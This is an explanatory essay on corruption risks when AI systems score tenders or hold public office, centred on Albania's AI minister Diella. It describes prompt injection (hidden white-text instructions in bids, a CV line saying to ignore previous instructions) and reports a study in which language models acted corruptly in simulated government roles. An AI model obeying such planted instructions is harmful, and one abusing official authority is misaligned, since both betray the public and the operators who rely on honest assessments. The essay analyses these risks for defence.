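# Anti-corruption rules for AI systems that hold public office or do official work

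## What an AI official is and what anti-corruption rules assume

An AI official is an AI system that a public body has given a title, or whose output decides or shapes an official decision. Governments have begun to use such systems to assess bids, claims and court filings, in some places with the stated aim of reducing corruption. But anti-corruption rules developed around human officials, and it is unclear which of them still work when software makes these assessments.

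Suppose a town needs a new school roof and issues a tender (an invitation to firms to bid for the contract). Three firms each submit an eighty-page bid. Price counts for 60 points out of 100 and the quality of the proposed work for 40.

If a procurement officer reads the bids, a firm can pay her or promise her brother a job. She may also own shares in one of the firms and so have a reason to favor it without being approached. She can use the 40 points for quality to favor a firm, awarding it 38 and its rival 29 and writing a paragraph to justify the gap.

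The town could instead use a language model to score the bids. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next; chatbots run on such models. Nobody can pay the model, but a bidder can add an instruction to give full marks for quality, in white type on a white page, which a person would never notice. An employee in the town's IT office can add a sentence to the system's standing instructions that rewards a certificate only one of the firms holds. The company that trained the model could also build in a preference that nobody in the town has the means to find.

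The bidder in this story is the submitter, the outside party whose document the AI reads. The town is the operator, the public body that configures and runs the system. The company that trained the model is the developer.

### What counts as corruption

Transparency International's *What is corruption?* defines corruption as "the abuse of entrusted power for private gain". The Basel Institute on Governance's *What is corruption* calls this the most widely used definition and adds that the gain may go to a single official, a family or a much larger group. So the person who abuses the power need not be the one who profits.

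The IT employee's conduct is clearly corrupt under this definition, because the town entrusted the employee with the system's instructions and the employee used them to favour a firm. The white text is harder to classify. The bidder gains, but the town never entrusted the bidder with anything, and the model that misapplied the criteria had nothing to gain. This looks more like a fraud on the office than a betrayal by the office-holder. The economist Robert Klitgaard gives a wider definition in *International Cooperation Against Corruption* (1998), "the misuse of office for unofficial ends", and lists fraud as a corrupt act alongside bribery, extortion and nepotism.

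Srivastava (2017), in *Tackling Corruption With Agents & ICT*, argues that a service can be corrupt even when no human delivers it. Under his test, a process is suspect if two similar requests lead to different results or take very different amounts of time or money. The test ignores motive, so an investigator doesn't have to look for a hidden payment. Srivastava concedes that it fails for one-off requests, and a request involving a school roof is close to one. The test would also miss a rigged criterion that the system applies equally to everyone, such as the certificate requirement.

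The absence of bribes also does not rule out abuse by the system itself. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) gave language models government roles, such as a treasury or a parliament, in a simulated state, and had a separate model judge the transcripts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet committed "core corruption" (direct abuse of authority or an exchange of value) in none of its runs under one set of institutions and in 60 percent under another. The institutions were stylised, the models are no longer the strongest, and nearly all the rates are multiples of ten, which suggests that each comes from about ten runs. The results are weak evidence for any particular rate, but they show that a model with no bank account can still act in ways a reader would call corrupt.

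### Klitgaard's formula

Klitgaard is best known for a formula from his 1988 book *Controlling Corruption*:

C = M + D − A

Corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. In the town, only one office can award the roof contract, so it has a monopoly. The 40 points for quality give the officer discretion, which is the freedom to choose between outcomes within the rules. If no one ever checks the officer's paragraph of justification, there is almost no accountability.

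The reasoning behind the letters is the principal-agent account of corruption, which U4, an anti-corruption resource centre in Norway, traces to Susan Rose-Ackerman's work of 1978 and to Klitgaard's book. A principal (the public) gives a task to an agent (the official), who has private interests and knows far more about her own work than the public can observe. A client, here the bidder, can then offer her a bribe to betray the public. Klitgaard calls corruption "a crime of calculation, not passion". In the simplest version of that calculation, an official offered a bribe B, with a chance p of getting caught and a penalty F, gains by accepting if B > p × F. He accepts that some people refuse regardless. For the others, his remedies are to break up or regulate monopolies, clarify discretion, and raise both the chance of detection and the penalty.

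*Klitgaard's Misleading "Corruption Formula"* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2014) criticizes each term of the formula. A firm that can choose between several offices can choose the corrupt one. Officials with too little discretion may break rules they think are foolish. Stricter accountability to superiors moves corruption up the hierarchy, and makes it worse if the superiors are more corrupt than their staff. Klitgaard replied in the comments that the formula had appeared in a text box in a much longer analysis, and that it helps people who blame culture or immorality to look at incentives instead. It seems fair to treat the formula as a list of places to look rather than as arithmetic.

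The objection about superiors is important for AI officials. A system that follows its operator's instructions exactly is fully accountable to the operator, but that accountability does not prevent corruption if the operator is corrupt. Corruption Watch, a South African campaign group, finds the same gap in the principal-agent model generally. The model assumes that the principal wants the public good, so it fails when the principal seeks personal benefit.

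Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* that six standard assumptions of the principal-agent model each have some counterpart when the agent is an AI system. The system's output clearly affects citizens, and its workings are even harder to observe than a clerk's. The assumption of self-interest fits less easily because an AI system has no intentions, but biased training data or a badly specified goal can still pull its output away from what the public wants. The model also assumes that the principal can dictate terms to the agent, which a government often cannot do if it depends on an outside vendor and has let its own experts go.

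The remedies apply less well to AI agents than the diagnosis does. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that rewards may not change how an AI agent pursues a goal, that monitoring may fail at machine speed and scale, and that nobody knows how to impose a fine or a social sanction on one. In the inequality above, B and F have no meaning for the model, but they still do for the people around it.

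Srivastava suggests that automation may reduce corruption because it forces a public body to specify exactly what goes in and what comes out, which removes discretion. That is true of an online form that rejects any application without a birth certificate, but not of a language model that marks "quality" out of 40. The town would buy such a model because nobody has managed to write the criteria as fixed rules, so the model would have about as much room for judgement as the officer had.

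### What four safeguards rely on

Recusal, audit trails, separation of duties and procurement rules each rest on some fact about people.

| Safeguard | What it is for | Human trait it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal: withdrawal of a decision-maker from a case because of a conflict of interest | Keeps a decision away from anyone who stands to gain from it | Officials have private interests, which they can declare |
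| Audit trail: a record from which an outsider can reconstruct what was decided, on what material and by which version of the system | Brings abuses to light afterwards | Officials fear detection |
| Separation of duties: splitting a transaction so that no single person or system can complete it alone | Makes one corrupt participant insufficient | Colleagues judge independently and may refuse to go along |
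| Procurement rules: open competition on published criteria | Lets the best offer win instead of the best-connected firm | Rival bidders watch one another and complain |

U4's glossary illustrates a conflict of interest with a member of parliament who sits on a healthcare committee and owns stock in a drug company. A language model doesn't own stock or fear auditors, and two copies of the same model are hardly independent colleagues. Of the four traits, only the rivalry among bidders is unchanged when an AI system replaces the officer, because the bidders are still firms with money at stake.

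### Why a document can work as an instruction

When the town's system scores a bid, software joins the operator's instructions ("score this bid for quality out of 40, using these criteria") and the bid into one text. It then splits this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts the next token, adds it to the text and repeats this until it has written a score. According to *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), every token passes through the same attention mechanism, the part of the model through which tokens influence one another. The model has no built-in distinction between instructions and material it should only read.

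Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions to the AI inside material it was only meant to read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. In the school roof case, the hidden instructions are in a bid instead of a CV.

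The post's title refers to an older attack, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending the command and the data separately, so the database cannot run the data as a command. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equally complete fix, because a model only predicts the next token. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged helper that an outsider may always be able to mislead.

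Developers use markers to show which parts of a text come from the operator, the user or an outside document, and they train the model to rank these sources. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these labels hold inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different markers and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity alone, which marker a passage carried. They then ran the classifier on a conversation about gardening that included the model's own written reasoning. With the correct markers, the classifier gave that reasoning an average 85 percent probability of being the model's reasoning. With all markers removed, the figure was 83 percent. When the researchers marked the whole conversation as user text, it was 85 percent again, and the probability of "user" was 2 percent. The model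 went by how the text sounded, so an AI official may treat a passage in a bid as the town's instructions if it sounds like them.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that attacks cannot be perfectly prevented in models that represent instructions and data in one shared space, unless the architecture enforces a separation. The proof does not rule out other designs, and LLMON is an attempt to train models to carry out only instructions that someone has explicitly invoked. The proof also does not establish how often attacks succeed, which only experiments can determine.

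The public record of incidents does not settle it either. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, ranked prompt injection first among risks to language-model applications in August 2026, for the third year in a row. Yet it would not have made the top ten by number of incidents alone, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026). OWASP says this is because teams work hard to defend against injection, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few people had tried injection yet.

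Manipulated input is any material given to an AI system to change its output by something other than the merits of the case. It includes hidden commands, but also material such as a bid padded with phrases that models happen to score highly. A filter for hidden commands would let that bid through because it contains no instructions.

### Two weak points

People can corrupt an AI official's decisions through what submitters feed in, or through what the operator and the developer control.

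A firm that hides white text in its bid needs no inside access. It only has to submit the bid before the deadline, though it cannot be sure the attempt will work. The attempt affects the cases in which that document appears, and it leaves evidence, because anyone who checks the file can find the text.

The operator controls the standing instructions, the criteria, the choice of model and the minimum score a bid needs to stay in. The developer can change the model itself with an update. Changing one sentence in the instructions or criteria affects every later tender but leaves no trace in the bids, and a losing bidder will probably mistake the result for policy. The people who can make these changes have salaries, debts and relatives, so the principal-agent account applies to them just as it does to a procurement officer.

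The two routes can also be combined. An employee might sell one bidder information about which phrases score well under the model's instructions, which is a familiar kind of leak, and the firm then uses those phrases in its bid to manipulate the model. A model that marks down bids written in clumsy English also harms bidders, but this is an error rather than an abuse, unless someone noticed the bias and left it alone because it suited them.

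### Four grades of role

How much harm either route can do depends on the job. Kolt separates AI systems that work as tools, with a person largely in control, from those that act on their own towards a goal. For official work a finer scale helps:

- An adviser supplies material that an official is free to ignore. The system summarises the three roof bids, and the officer scores them herself.
- An assessor produces a finding that feeds into the decision, such as a score or a warning flag. Wuttke and colleagues mention systems that sort applications by eligibility and flag anomalies for staff to look at.
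- A decider produces an outcome that takes effect unless somebody steps in.
- A holder of a title occupies a public office in name, as Diella has done since Albania appointed it a minister in 2025.

Human review, the requirement that a person examine an AI output before it takes effect, keeps an AI assessor from becoming a decider, but the review can become cursory. If an officer signs off two hundred scores in an afternoon, the system is in practice a decider, even if it is formally an assessor. A system's title is also poor evidence of its power. A system with an official title may only give advice, while a little-known scoring tool determines who gets the roofing contract.

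## Where governments have given AI systems official roles

Albania was the first country to name an AI system as a minister. The minister, Diella, is supposed to take corruption out of public tenders. In November 2026, more than a year after the appointment, the government was still preparing to build the procurement system that Diella would work in. Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating whether the agency that created Diella had rigged tenders.

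### From chatbot to minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents and services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI, its Albanian initials) built it on OpenAI models, which Microsoft supplies through its Azure cloud service. AKSHI wrote the scripts that guide Diella's answers, so it is the operator, on the government's behalf, and OpenAI is the developer.

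By mid-2025 Diella had helped people obtain more than 36,000 documents, but it only directed them to the right service. The portal's existing software produced the documents. A second version of Diella added a voice and an animated woman in traditional dress. The actor who provided the face and voice later took the government to court, alleging that it had used them without permission to create the minister. The government denies this.

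In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama included Diella in his new cabinet as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a human politician answers for it, at least formally. On 18 September he showed parliament a video of Diella giving a speech. Opposition members protested, and the sitting ended after 25 minutes without the planned debate on the cabinet and its programme. Parliament approved the cabinet without debating what Diella would be allowed to do, with 82 members of the governing party voting in favour and the opposition not voting.

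Rama promised that public tenders would be "100% free of corruption". According to GovInsider's *Using bits and bytes to fight corruption*, the plan at that time was for Diella to eventually handle all of the government's procurement decisions. That would have made it a decider with a very large budget. But The Decoder's *Albania turns to AI in fight against corruption in public contracts* pointed out that it was unclear how much human oversight there would be.

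### The investigation of AKSHI

In December 2025 SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, announced an investigation into AKSHI's tenders. According to the web encyclopedia entry *AKSHI public procurement scandal*, the announcement came on 16 December, and the case involves eight suspects and at least twelve rigged procedures.

The fullest English summary is IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency, AKSHI, of steering tenders to a criminal group in return for kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. The tenders in question did not include the development of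 Diella, the AI minister.

Prosecutors also suspect that the group kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. If true, this matters for any plan to automate procurement, because it would still rely on rival bidders to complain.

Reports differ on how far the case has progressed. In January 2026, a *New York Times* article by Lara Jakes, republished as *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, said the agency's leaders were accused of rigging tenders. An Albanian-language report from the same month, *Shqiperia krijoi Diellen per ta luftuar korrupsionin*, adds that the director and deputy director were under house arrest but that prosecutors had not yet formally charged them. By August, IntelliNews was reporting that both had been "charged" with violating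 procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, but that nobody had been indicted.

The case may have progressed between January and August, but the difference is probably mostly in wording. While an investigation is still open, Albanian prosecutors can register an accusation against someone, and a court can restrict that person's movements. Some journalists call this being charged, while others use the word only for the later step that sends a case to trial.

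According to the autumn reports, the case is still under investigation and has not gone to trial. On 12 October the former director spent more than three hours at the prosecutors' office, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*, and she has to report there twice a month. No court has ruled on whether any of the accused is guilty.

The investigation has spread beyond AKSHI. Police arrested Ergys Agasi, a businessman and former environment ministry official, on 26 August 2026. According to Gazeta Jon's *Ergys Agasi, ‘koordinatori’ me ndikim në majat e pushtetit* (2026), prosecutors accuse him of leading the group that manipulated the tenders. On 21 September a court suspended the head of the state intelligence service and placed her under house arrest, on suspicion that she had helped Agasi while he was a fugitive and might have passed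 him secret information.

Faktor.al's *Agasi paguante për të marrë informacionet e SHISH, ju nisi 950 mijë* (2026) gives the prosecutors' account of the money. In Agasi's office, investigators found a handwritten note of a sum, 119,162,400 lek, or about €1.2 million. One of two firms that had jointly won an AKSHI tender worth about €18 million transferred exactly that amount to a construction company with no connection to information technology. The construction company paid €290,000 for Agasi's Range Rover and sent €420,000 to another firm, which made two payments of €250,000 to a company in Germany in March 2024. The stated purpose of these payments was the design of a shopping centre in Tirana that was never built. Prosecutors suspect that the money was meant for the intelligence chief, through her brothers.

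A model that scored AKSHI's tenders perfectly on their published criteria would have had no reason to suspect the winning firms, because these payments would not have appeared in the bids. The alleged evidence was a piece of paper in an office and a series of bank transfers. The allegations concern the people who ran the agency that controls Diella, but don't involve any tampering with Diella itself.

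### The November 2026 procurement model

On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new model for public procurement. A specialised body, the Centralised Purchasing Operator, is to plan and carry out purchases for the ministries, with advice from UNOPS, the United Nations agency for project services and procurement. The government's text of the speech, published as the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë, siguri*, lists three tasks that Diella is to supervise:

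- the drafting of technical specifications, which set out what the state wants to buy
- the calculation of price ceilings, the most it will pay
- the examination and evaluation of bids

In the school roof tender, the specifications would set the roof's materials and the certificates a bidder needs. The ceiling would cap the price, and the evaluation would include the 40 points for quality. A dishonest official can favour a firm at any of these stages. The specifications are perhaps the most useful to him, since a requirement that only one firm can meet determines the winner before anyone opens a bid.

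The speech does not make clear whether "supervise" means that Diella would write the specification or only check one that an official has written. Rama said Diella was being prepared to offer "solutions with intelligent algorithms" for every stage, which would fit either reading. He also wants AI to analyse risks and help draft the tender documents.

A more concrete proposal would give each company a virtual file that draws on more than 40 public registers, so that bidders no longer have to collect and submit certificates. This would leave less room for manipulated input, because firms would submit fewer documents in which they could hide instructions. But each firm would still write its own technical proposal, which is the part a language model would have to judge. The state would also depend more on whoever maintains the registers and the connections between them.

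Prime Minister Rama's statements about who will decide tenders have changed. On 10 November, a headline from the public broadcaster RTSH about his visit to Paris quoted him as saying that Albania is aiming for public procurement "entirely with artificial intelligence" (Aleksi (2026), in *“IA do të jetë ndryshim loje”, Rama nga Parisi*). A week later, at the presentation of the new model, he said that people would again make the decisions. Both statements could be true if every tender passes through the AI and a person approves each result. Diella would then be an assessor, provided that the person's review was more than cursory.

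The second statement appears in Top Channel's *“Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni”, kryeministri Rama zbulon rolin që do të ketë* (2026), which also reports that another assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella and deal with "a series of procurement processes". Rama did not explain how the two would divide the work. If they share a model and an operator, Gjoni adds little independent checking.

Rama also promised that losing bidders would be able to go through a tender's records one by one, by hand, so that the process could be examined outside Diella. This is a sensible commitment, but its value depends heavily on what the records contain. A losing firm that sees only the scores can check that they were added up correctly, but it would also need Diella's instructions to find out whether someone had changed a sentence in them the week before.

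### What was running by the end of 2026

Almost all of this is still a plan. In the same speech, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system. At the signing of the agreement with UNOPS, Delina Ibrahimaj, the economy and innovation minister, had set a target of bringing AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, presumably 2027. According to the Media and Information Agency's announcement, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, UNOPS will provide technical support for six months, which would cover only the early part of the work.

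A news summary on the website Charter97 (2026) cites a December 2025 analysis by experts from the German Council on Foreign Relations, according to which Diella had already made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. This seems to contradict the timetable, since the government was only about to start building the system eleven months later. The experts may have meant Albania's existing electronic procurement, or the summary may have simplified what they wrote. Either way, the claim is too indirect to count as evidence that an AI minister reduces corruption. Diella also cannot be the reason for the long fall in uncontested tenders that Rama cited in his speech, since he measured it from 2012.

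Diella has the title of minister but for now works as a guide to public services. Albania has not tested whether an AI official reduces corruption in tenders.

### Other governments

Some governments have given AI systems less prominent titles but more clearly defined jobs. These arrangements date from 2025 or earlier and may have changed since.

In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become a non-voting advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. The system would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies.

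In October 2025, Samruk-Kazyna, the fund that holds the Kazakh state's shares in many of the country's largest companies, gave an AI system called SKAI a voting seat on its board of directors. The other directors can outvote SKAI, but its vote can decide the matter when they are split. The board is supposed to supervise the fund's managers, so if those managers control SKAI's instructions, they control one of the votes on their own supervision.

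The Chinese and Brazilian systems have no official titles and are closer to everyday official work. Chinese procurement platforms use software to help score bids and to look for signs of collusion, such as bids from supposedly competing firms prepared on the same computer. But Chinese law leaves the evaluation to a committee made up mostly of outside experts.

Brazil's ALICE screens federal tenders and alerts auditors to possible irregularities. It mainly reads what public bodies publish about their own tenders, so the official who drafted a notice is more likely than a bidder to have a motive to mislead it. Galileu, an assistant developed in Brazil's labour courts, is instead exposed to manipulation by litigants, because it reads their filings and helps judges draft rulings. Someone has already tried to manipulate it with hidden instructions.

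| System | What it does | Who can overrule it | Grade of role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diella (Albania) | Guides people to public services; its tender work is still a plan | Officials, who are to keep the final decision on tenders | Title-holder in name, adviser in practice |
| National AI System (UAE) | Advises the cabinet and public boards | Ministers and directors | Adviser with a title |
| SKAI (Kazakhstan) | Casts one vote on the board of a state fund | The other directors, by majority | Title-holder with a share in decisions |
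| Bid-checking software (China) | Flags possible collusion and helps with scoring | The evaluation committee | Assessor |
| ALICE (Brazil) | Flags possible irregularities in tenders | Auditors | Assessor |
| Galileu (Brazil) | Helps to draft rulings from the parties' filings | The judge | Adviser |

A person or a committee can formally overrule every one of these systems, but that power is less effective when the human decision-maker sees only what the system has selected. A judge who starts from Galileu's draft can still check it against the case file, but an auditor who relies on ALICE's alerts may never look at a tender that ALICE failed to flag.

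## The case that an AI official is harder to corrupt

The simplest argument for an AI official is that a bribe needs a person to accept it. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. Telegrafi's *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement* also quotes Rama describing a plan to have AI handle the whole procurement process, "with a very high percentage of the process not involving humans".

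A bidder for a school roof contract can offer money to the officer who scores the bids, exploit her debts or threaten her at home. She may also hope to work for one of the firms later. None of this would sway a language model, which has no bank account, family or career and cannot be frightened. The model also scores every bid from the same instructions, whereas four procurement officers in one town would probably each apply a different standard.

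An AI official's decisions are also easier to audit. Software can store the bid, the instructions and the score, whereas a human officer's real reasons exist only in her head. An auditor who suspects favouritism can run the same bid through the model again under another firm's name and see whether the score changes. This test would not work on a human officer because she would remember the first bid.

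Even if the model is mediocre at judging roofing bids, firms have no reason to offer bribes to a scorer that nobody can pay. But the argument does require the model to make the decision, and the Albanian government has been less consistent on that point. The speech that Diella's avatar delivered to parliament described it as "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025), and Rama now says that people will decide. If an officer makes the final decision, a bidder can still bribe her. The system may still help, because she would have to overrule a recorded score, which is riskier than writing the score herself.

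### What happens to discretion

In Klitgaard's formula, corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. The town keeps its monopoly over the roof contract no matter who scores the bids, and the stored record raises accountability if somebody reads it. Most of the promised benefit therefore has to come from reducing discretion.

The town could remove all discretion by dropping the 40 points for quality and giving the contract to the cheapest licensed firm. If a language model awards those points instead, the discretion remains, but no official can adjust a score in return for a bribe.

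The argument assumes that corruption falls when officials have less discretion. Economists have tested this assumption on human officials and ordinary software. Their data predate the use of language models in tenders, so they are evidence about whether it helps to take discretion away from officials, but not about whether it is safe to give that discretion to a model.

### Electronic tenders in India and Indonesia

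Before Indian states moved their road tenders online, some officials seem to have picked winners by disqualifying every other bidder. Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues (2016), in *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?*, examined a random sample of 188 rural road contracts from Uttar Pradesh. Only 33 attracted more than one bid. Officials disqualified bidders on technical grounds in 24 of those, and each time exactly one firm was left.

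The electronic systems put invitations to bid in a searchable database and let firms upload their documents. In India they also hid firms' names and prices from officials until the technical check was over. Nine Indian states had adopted such a system by August 2009. Indonesia's public works ministry introduced a similar one province by province, though firms there still had to submit the final bid by hand.

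The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares how results changed in places that adopted the system with how they changed over the same years in places that had not. This filters out anything that changed everywhere at once, such as the price of asphalt. It would mislead if the adopters had been improving faster anyway, so the researchers checked whether early trends in contract values predicted when a place would adopt the system, and found no link.

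| Outcome | India (rural roads) | Indonesia (public works) |
|---|---|---|
| Winner comes from the same district or province | Down 11 percentage points, from 58% | Down 23 points for consulting contracts, from 65%; no clear change for construction |
| Contract price | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Work finished late | No detectable change, from 78% | Down 16 points for construction, from 96% |
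| Finished roads rated satisfactory at first inspection | Up 12 points, from 83% | No data |

The price result counts somewhat against the expectation that software will reduce bribery. If firms had been adding bribes to their prices, cleaner tenders should have cost less, but in India the researchers could rule out a fall of more than about 3 percent in contract values. The Indonesian estimates are too imprecise to rule out a larger fall.

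Road quality improved mainly because better contractors won the contracts. Less corruption could explain this, since an official who sells contracts has no particular reason to sell them to the best builder. But it could also be that distant firms were now able to find out about the tenders. Lewis-Faupel and colleagues did not observe bribes, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

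The Indian engineers who did the technical checks also kept their discretion. If the system worked as intended, they could not see the bidder's identity, or see or change the price, until they had finished. A town could hide names and prices from its procurement officer in the same way without buying a language model.

These results may also not apply elsewhere, because the Indian road programme largely fixed its specifications nationally, leaving local officials little room to change them. The researchers note that an officer who can no longer steer a contract to a favoured firm might instead change the requirements so that only that firm can meet them.

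### How much waste comes from bribes

Even an honest buyer can overpay. In *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending*, Prat, Bandiera and Valletti tried to measure how much of the waste in Italian public purchasing came from corruption. They call waste "active" when the decision-maker benefits from it, as with a bribe, and "passive" when the decision-maker does not, as with red tape.

Researchers studied purchases of standardised goods by Italian public bodies, some of which paid systematically more than others. Italy had set up a national procurement agency, and public bodies could buy from it instead of from their usual suppliers. An office that overpays because someone is taking a cut has a reason to avoid the agency, since buying there would end the cut, while an office that is just bad at purchasing should welcome the help. The researchers used data on which offices bought from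 the agency to estimate that passive waste, which comes from poor purchasing rather than corruption, made up 83 percent of the total waste.

On that estimate, removing every bribe would have saved only about a sixth of the wasted money. An AI system might reduce some of the rest by comparing prices quickly, but that is an argument about competence, and it also supports using a central agency staffed by people. The estimate also comes from goods with an obvious going rate. A padded price is harder to spot on something like a school roof, so corruption could account for a larger share of the waste in such purchases.

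### When discretion does harm

Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues (2020) came closest to testing discretion directly, in *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement*. They matched more than 200,000 Italian auctions of contracts for buildings and roads, held between 2000 and 2016, with confidential records of people the police had investigated for corruption. Firms with at least one owner or top manager in those records won 17 percent of the contracts.

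Investigations are an imperfect measure of corruption, because suspects may be innocent and the police may miss the most skilful offenders. But convictions would have been a worse measure, because Italian corruption cases are hard to prove and often exceed the legal time limit.

Italian officials had discretion to invite selected firms to negotiate instead of opening a tender to everyone. Overall, these negotiated contracts were no more likely than open ones to go to an investigated firm. But when officials invited fewer firms than the law normally required, the chance that an investigated firm won was 1.9 percentage points higher, or 11 percent in relative terms.

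Officials could also judge bids on more than price, as the town does with its 40 points for quality. Investigated firms were 1 percentage point more likely to win these scored auctions than price-only ones, a relative increase of 6 percent. Officials under suspicion chose scored auctions, or negotiations with too few firms, more often than their colleagues.

Officials' discretion may matter little when firms still have to compete. Italy raised the limit on contracts that officials could negotiate from €300,000 to €1 million, and the share of contracts they negotiated rose from 10 percent in 2006 to 60 percent in 2012. Officials invited enough firms in 83 percent of the negotiated cases. Decarolis and colleagues calculate that the change increased the number of investigated winners by only 0.05 percent, while delays fell by 14 percent.

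These are correlations, and officials did not choose their procedures at random. Still, they suggest that discretion and monopoly may multiply each other's effects, whereas Klitgaard's formula adds them. Discretion would then do most of its damage where few firms compete, and a government could get much of the benefit it hopes for from an AI official by making sure that enough firms bid.

The result on scored auctions is more encouraging for supporters of AI officials, because scoring quality is the job they would give to a model. But a commission evaluates the bids in these auctions, so much of the individual official's power lies in choosing the criteria and their weights. In a case that reached Italy's Supreme Court in 2007, officials in Santa Maria Capua Vetere had drafted calls for tenders on the advice of favoured firms, for example by requiring a specific brand of machinery. A model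 could have scored every bid in those tenders correctly and still given the contracts to the same firms.

### Albania's own figures

In his speech of 17 November 2026, Rama said that tenders without prior notice had fallen from 31 percent of all procedures in 2012 to 2.4 percent in 2025, according to the Media and Information Agency's text. In these tenders, a public body negotiates directly with firms it has chosen. Rama offered the drop as proof that Albania was not starting from zero, and did not credit Diella with it.

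Other sources show that most of the fall came before Diella started work in January 2025. Tirana Times cites a European Court of Auditors report that put negotiated procedures at about 30 percent for 2010 to 2016. The share was 31.8 percent, or 2,234 procedures, in 2017, according to Tirana Times' *Public tenders with limited competition increased during election year* (2018). It was down to 2.9 percent by 2023 and 2.3 percent in 2024, according to the European Commission findings in Euronews Albania's *EU Report*. That left little to cut in 2025, and the share that year was practically unchanged.

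Electronic tendering alone can't explain the fall either. Albania had run most of its procurement electronically since 2009, and the share of tenders without notice barely changed for eight years. But those tenders joined the electronic system only in 2018, according to a document published by the Open Government Partnership, an international body through which governments commit to reforms. That could matter because, according to a presentation published by the OSCE, a European security organisation, public bodies became more accountable for using the procedure and the national procurement agency could watch closely for abuse.

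A new procurement law followed in 2020, and Albania was also aligning its rules with the European Union's. The timing fits all of these explanations, and the changes probably worked together. Officials had less freedom to avoid competition, and a regulator could see when they used the freedom they still had. This supports the idea that limiting discretion helps, but Albania limited it with ordinary software and supervision.

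It is also unclear how much corruption fell. A public body can publish a notice and still write the tender to suit one firm. Eight years after the move to electronic tenders, Tirana Times (2017) reported that public bodies were using discriminatory criteria, apparently to select winners in advance. Rama later said that 70 percent of 936 procedures in 2020 and early 2021 had problems with how their criteria were drafted, according to Albanian Daily News' *PM Reveals Report on Public Procurement*. Some of these problems may have been honest mistakes.

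Rama's figures on competition look better. In 2025, 23 percent of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3 percent in the European Union. This comparison favours Albania, but a count of bids does not show whether the losing firms had a chance, and it would have included the disqualified bidders in Uttar Pradesh.

### The cheapest route that remains

Suppose the town's model works as promised and no officer can influence the scores. The firm that used to bribe the officer still wants the contract, so it will look for the easiest way left to get it. If the only alternative to a €5,000 bribe were to break into a well-guarded server, most roofing firms would give up.

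But the firm also writes eighty pages that the model will read. If the contract would bring €50,000 in profit and a hidden instruction in those pages raises the firm's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, the attempt is worth €2,500 on average. It costs almost nothing and needs no accomplice who might report it, so only the risk of getting caught would make it not worth trying. Supporters of AI officials therefore have to show that such attempts hardly ever work, or that firms who make them are usually punished. GovInsider, which was otherwise hopeful about Diella, warned that even the best AI systems are extremely vulnerable to manipulation.

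Proponents also have to show that bribing the people around the model is harder than bribing the officer it replaced. People still write the specifications, and someone can still edit the model's instructions. A firm might pay more for one edit than it ever paid for a score, because the edit would also affect later tenders. In Albania, AKSHI controls those instructions, and prosecutors suspect its former leaders of rigging tenders without using AI.

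## The case that corruption moves to those who control the system

Critics of AI officials expect corruption to move to the people who control the model instead of disappearing. In their view, power over tenders passes from many procurement officers to the few people who write the model's instructions, choose its data and set the minimum scores.

*The corruption risks of artificial intelligence*, a working paper for Transparency International by Köbis, Starke and Edward-Gill (2022), uses the term "corrupt AI" for the abuse of AI systems by public power holders for private gain. Power holders can design, manipulate or apply a system corruptly. Corrupt application requires no tampering, since a town could run an unbiased model but use it only for tenders in which none of the mayor's friends are bidding.

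Transparency International's *Bribes for bias* (2023) argues that someone who bribes a person might influence 100 people, while someone who corrupts an algorithm can affect millions. This scale can also make a bribe more worth taking. If a firm offers the procurement officer €5,000 for one contract, and she has a 10 percent chance of getting caught and losing €100,000, her expected penalty is €10,000 and she does better to refuse. An employee who can edit the model's instructions might win the firm ten contracts with one edit. At the same rate per contract, and with the same risk and penalty, he would collect €50,000 against an expected penalty of €10,000. An edit that stays in place for ten tenders is probably easier to discover than one inflated score, but his risk of getting caught would have to reach 50 percent to deter him.

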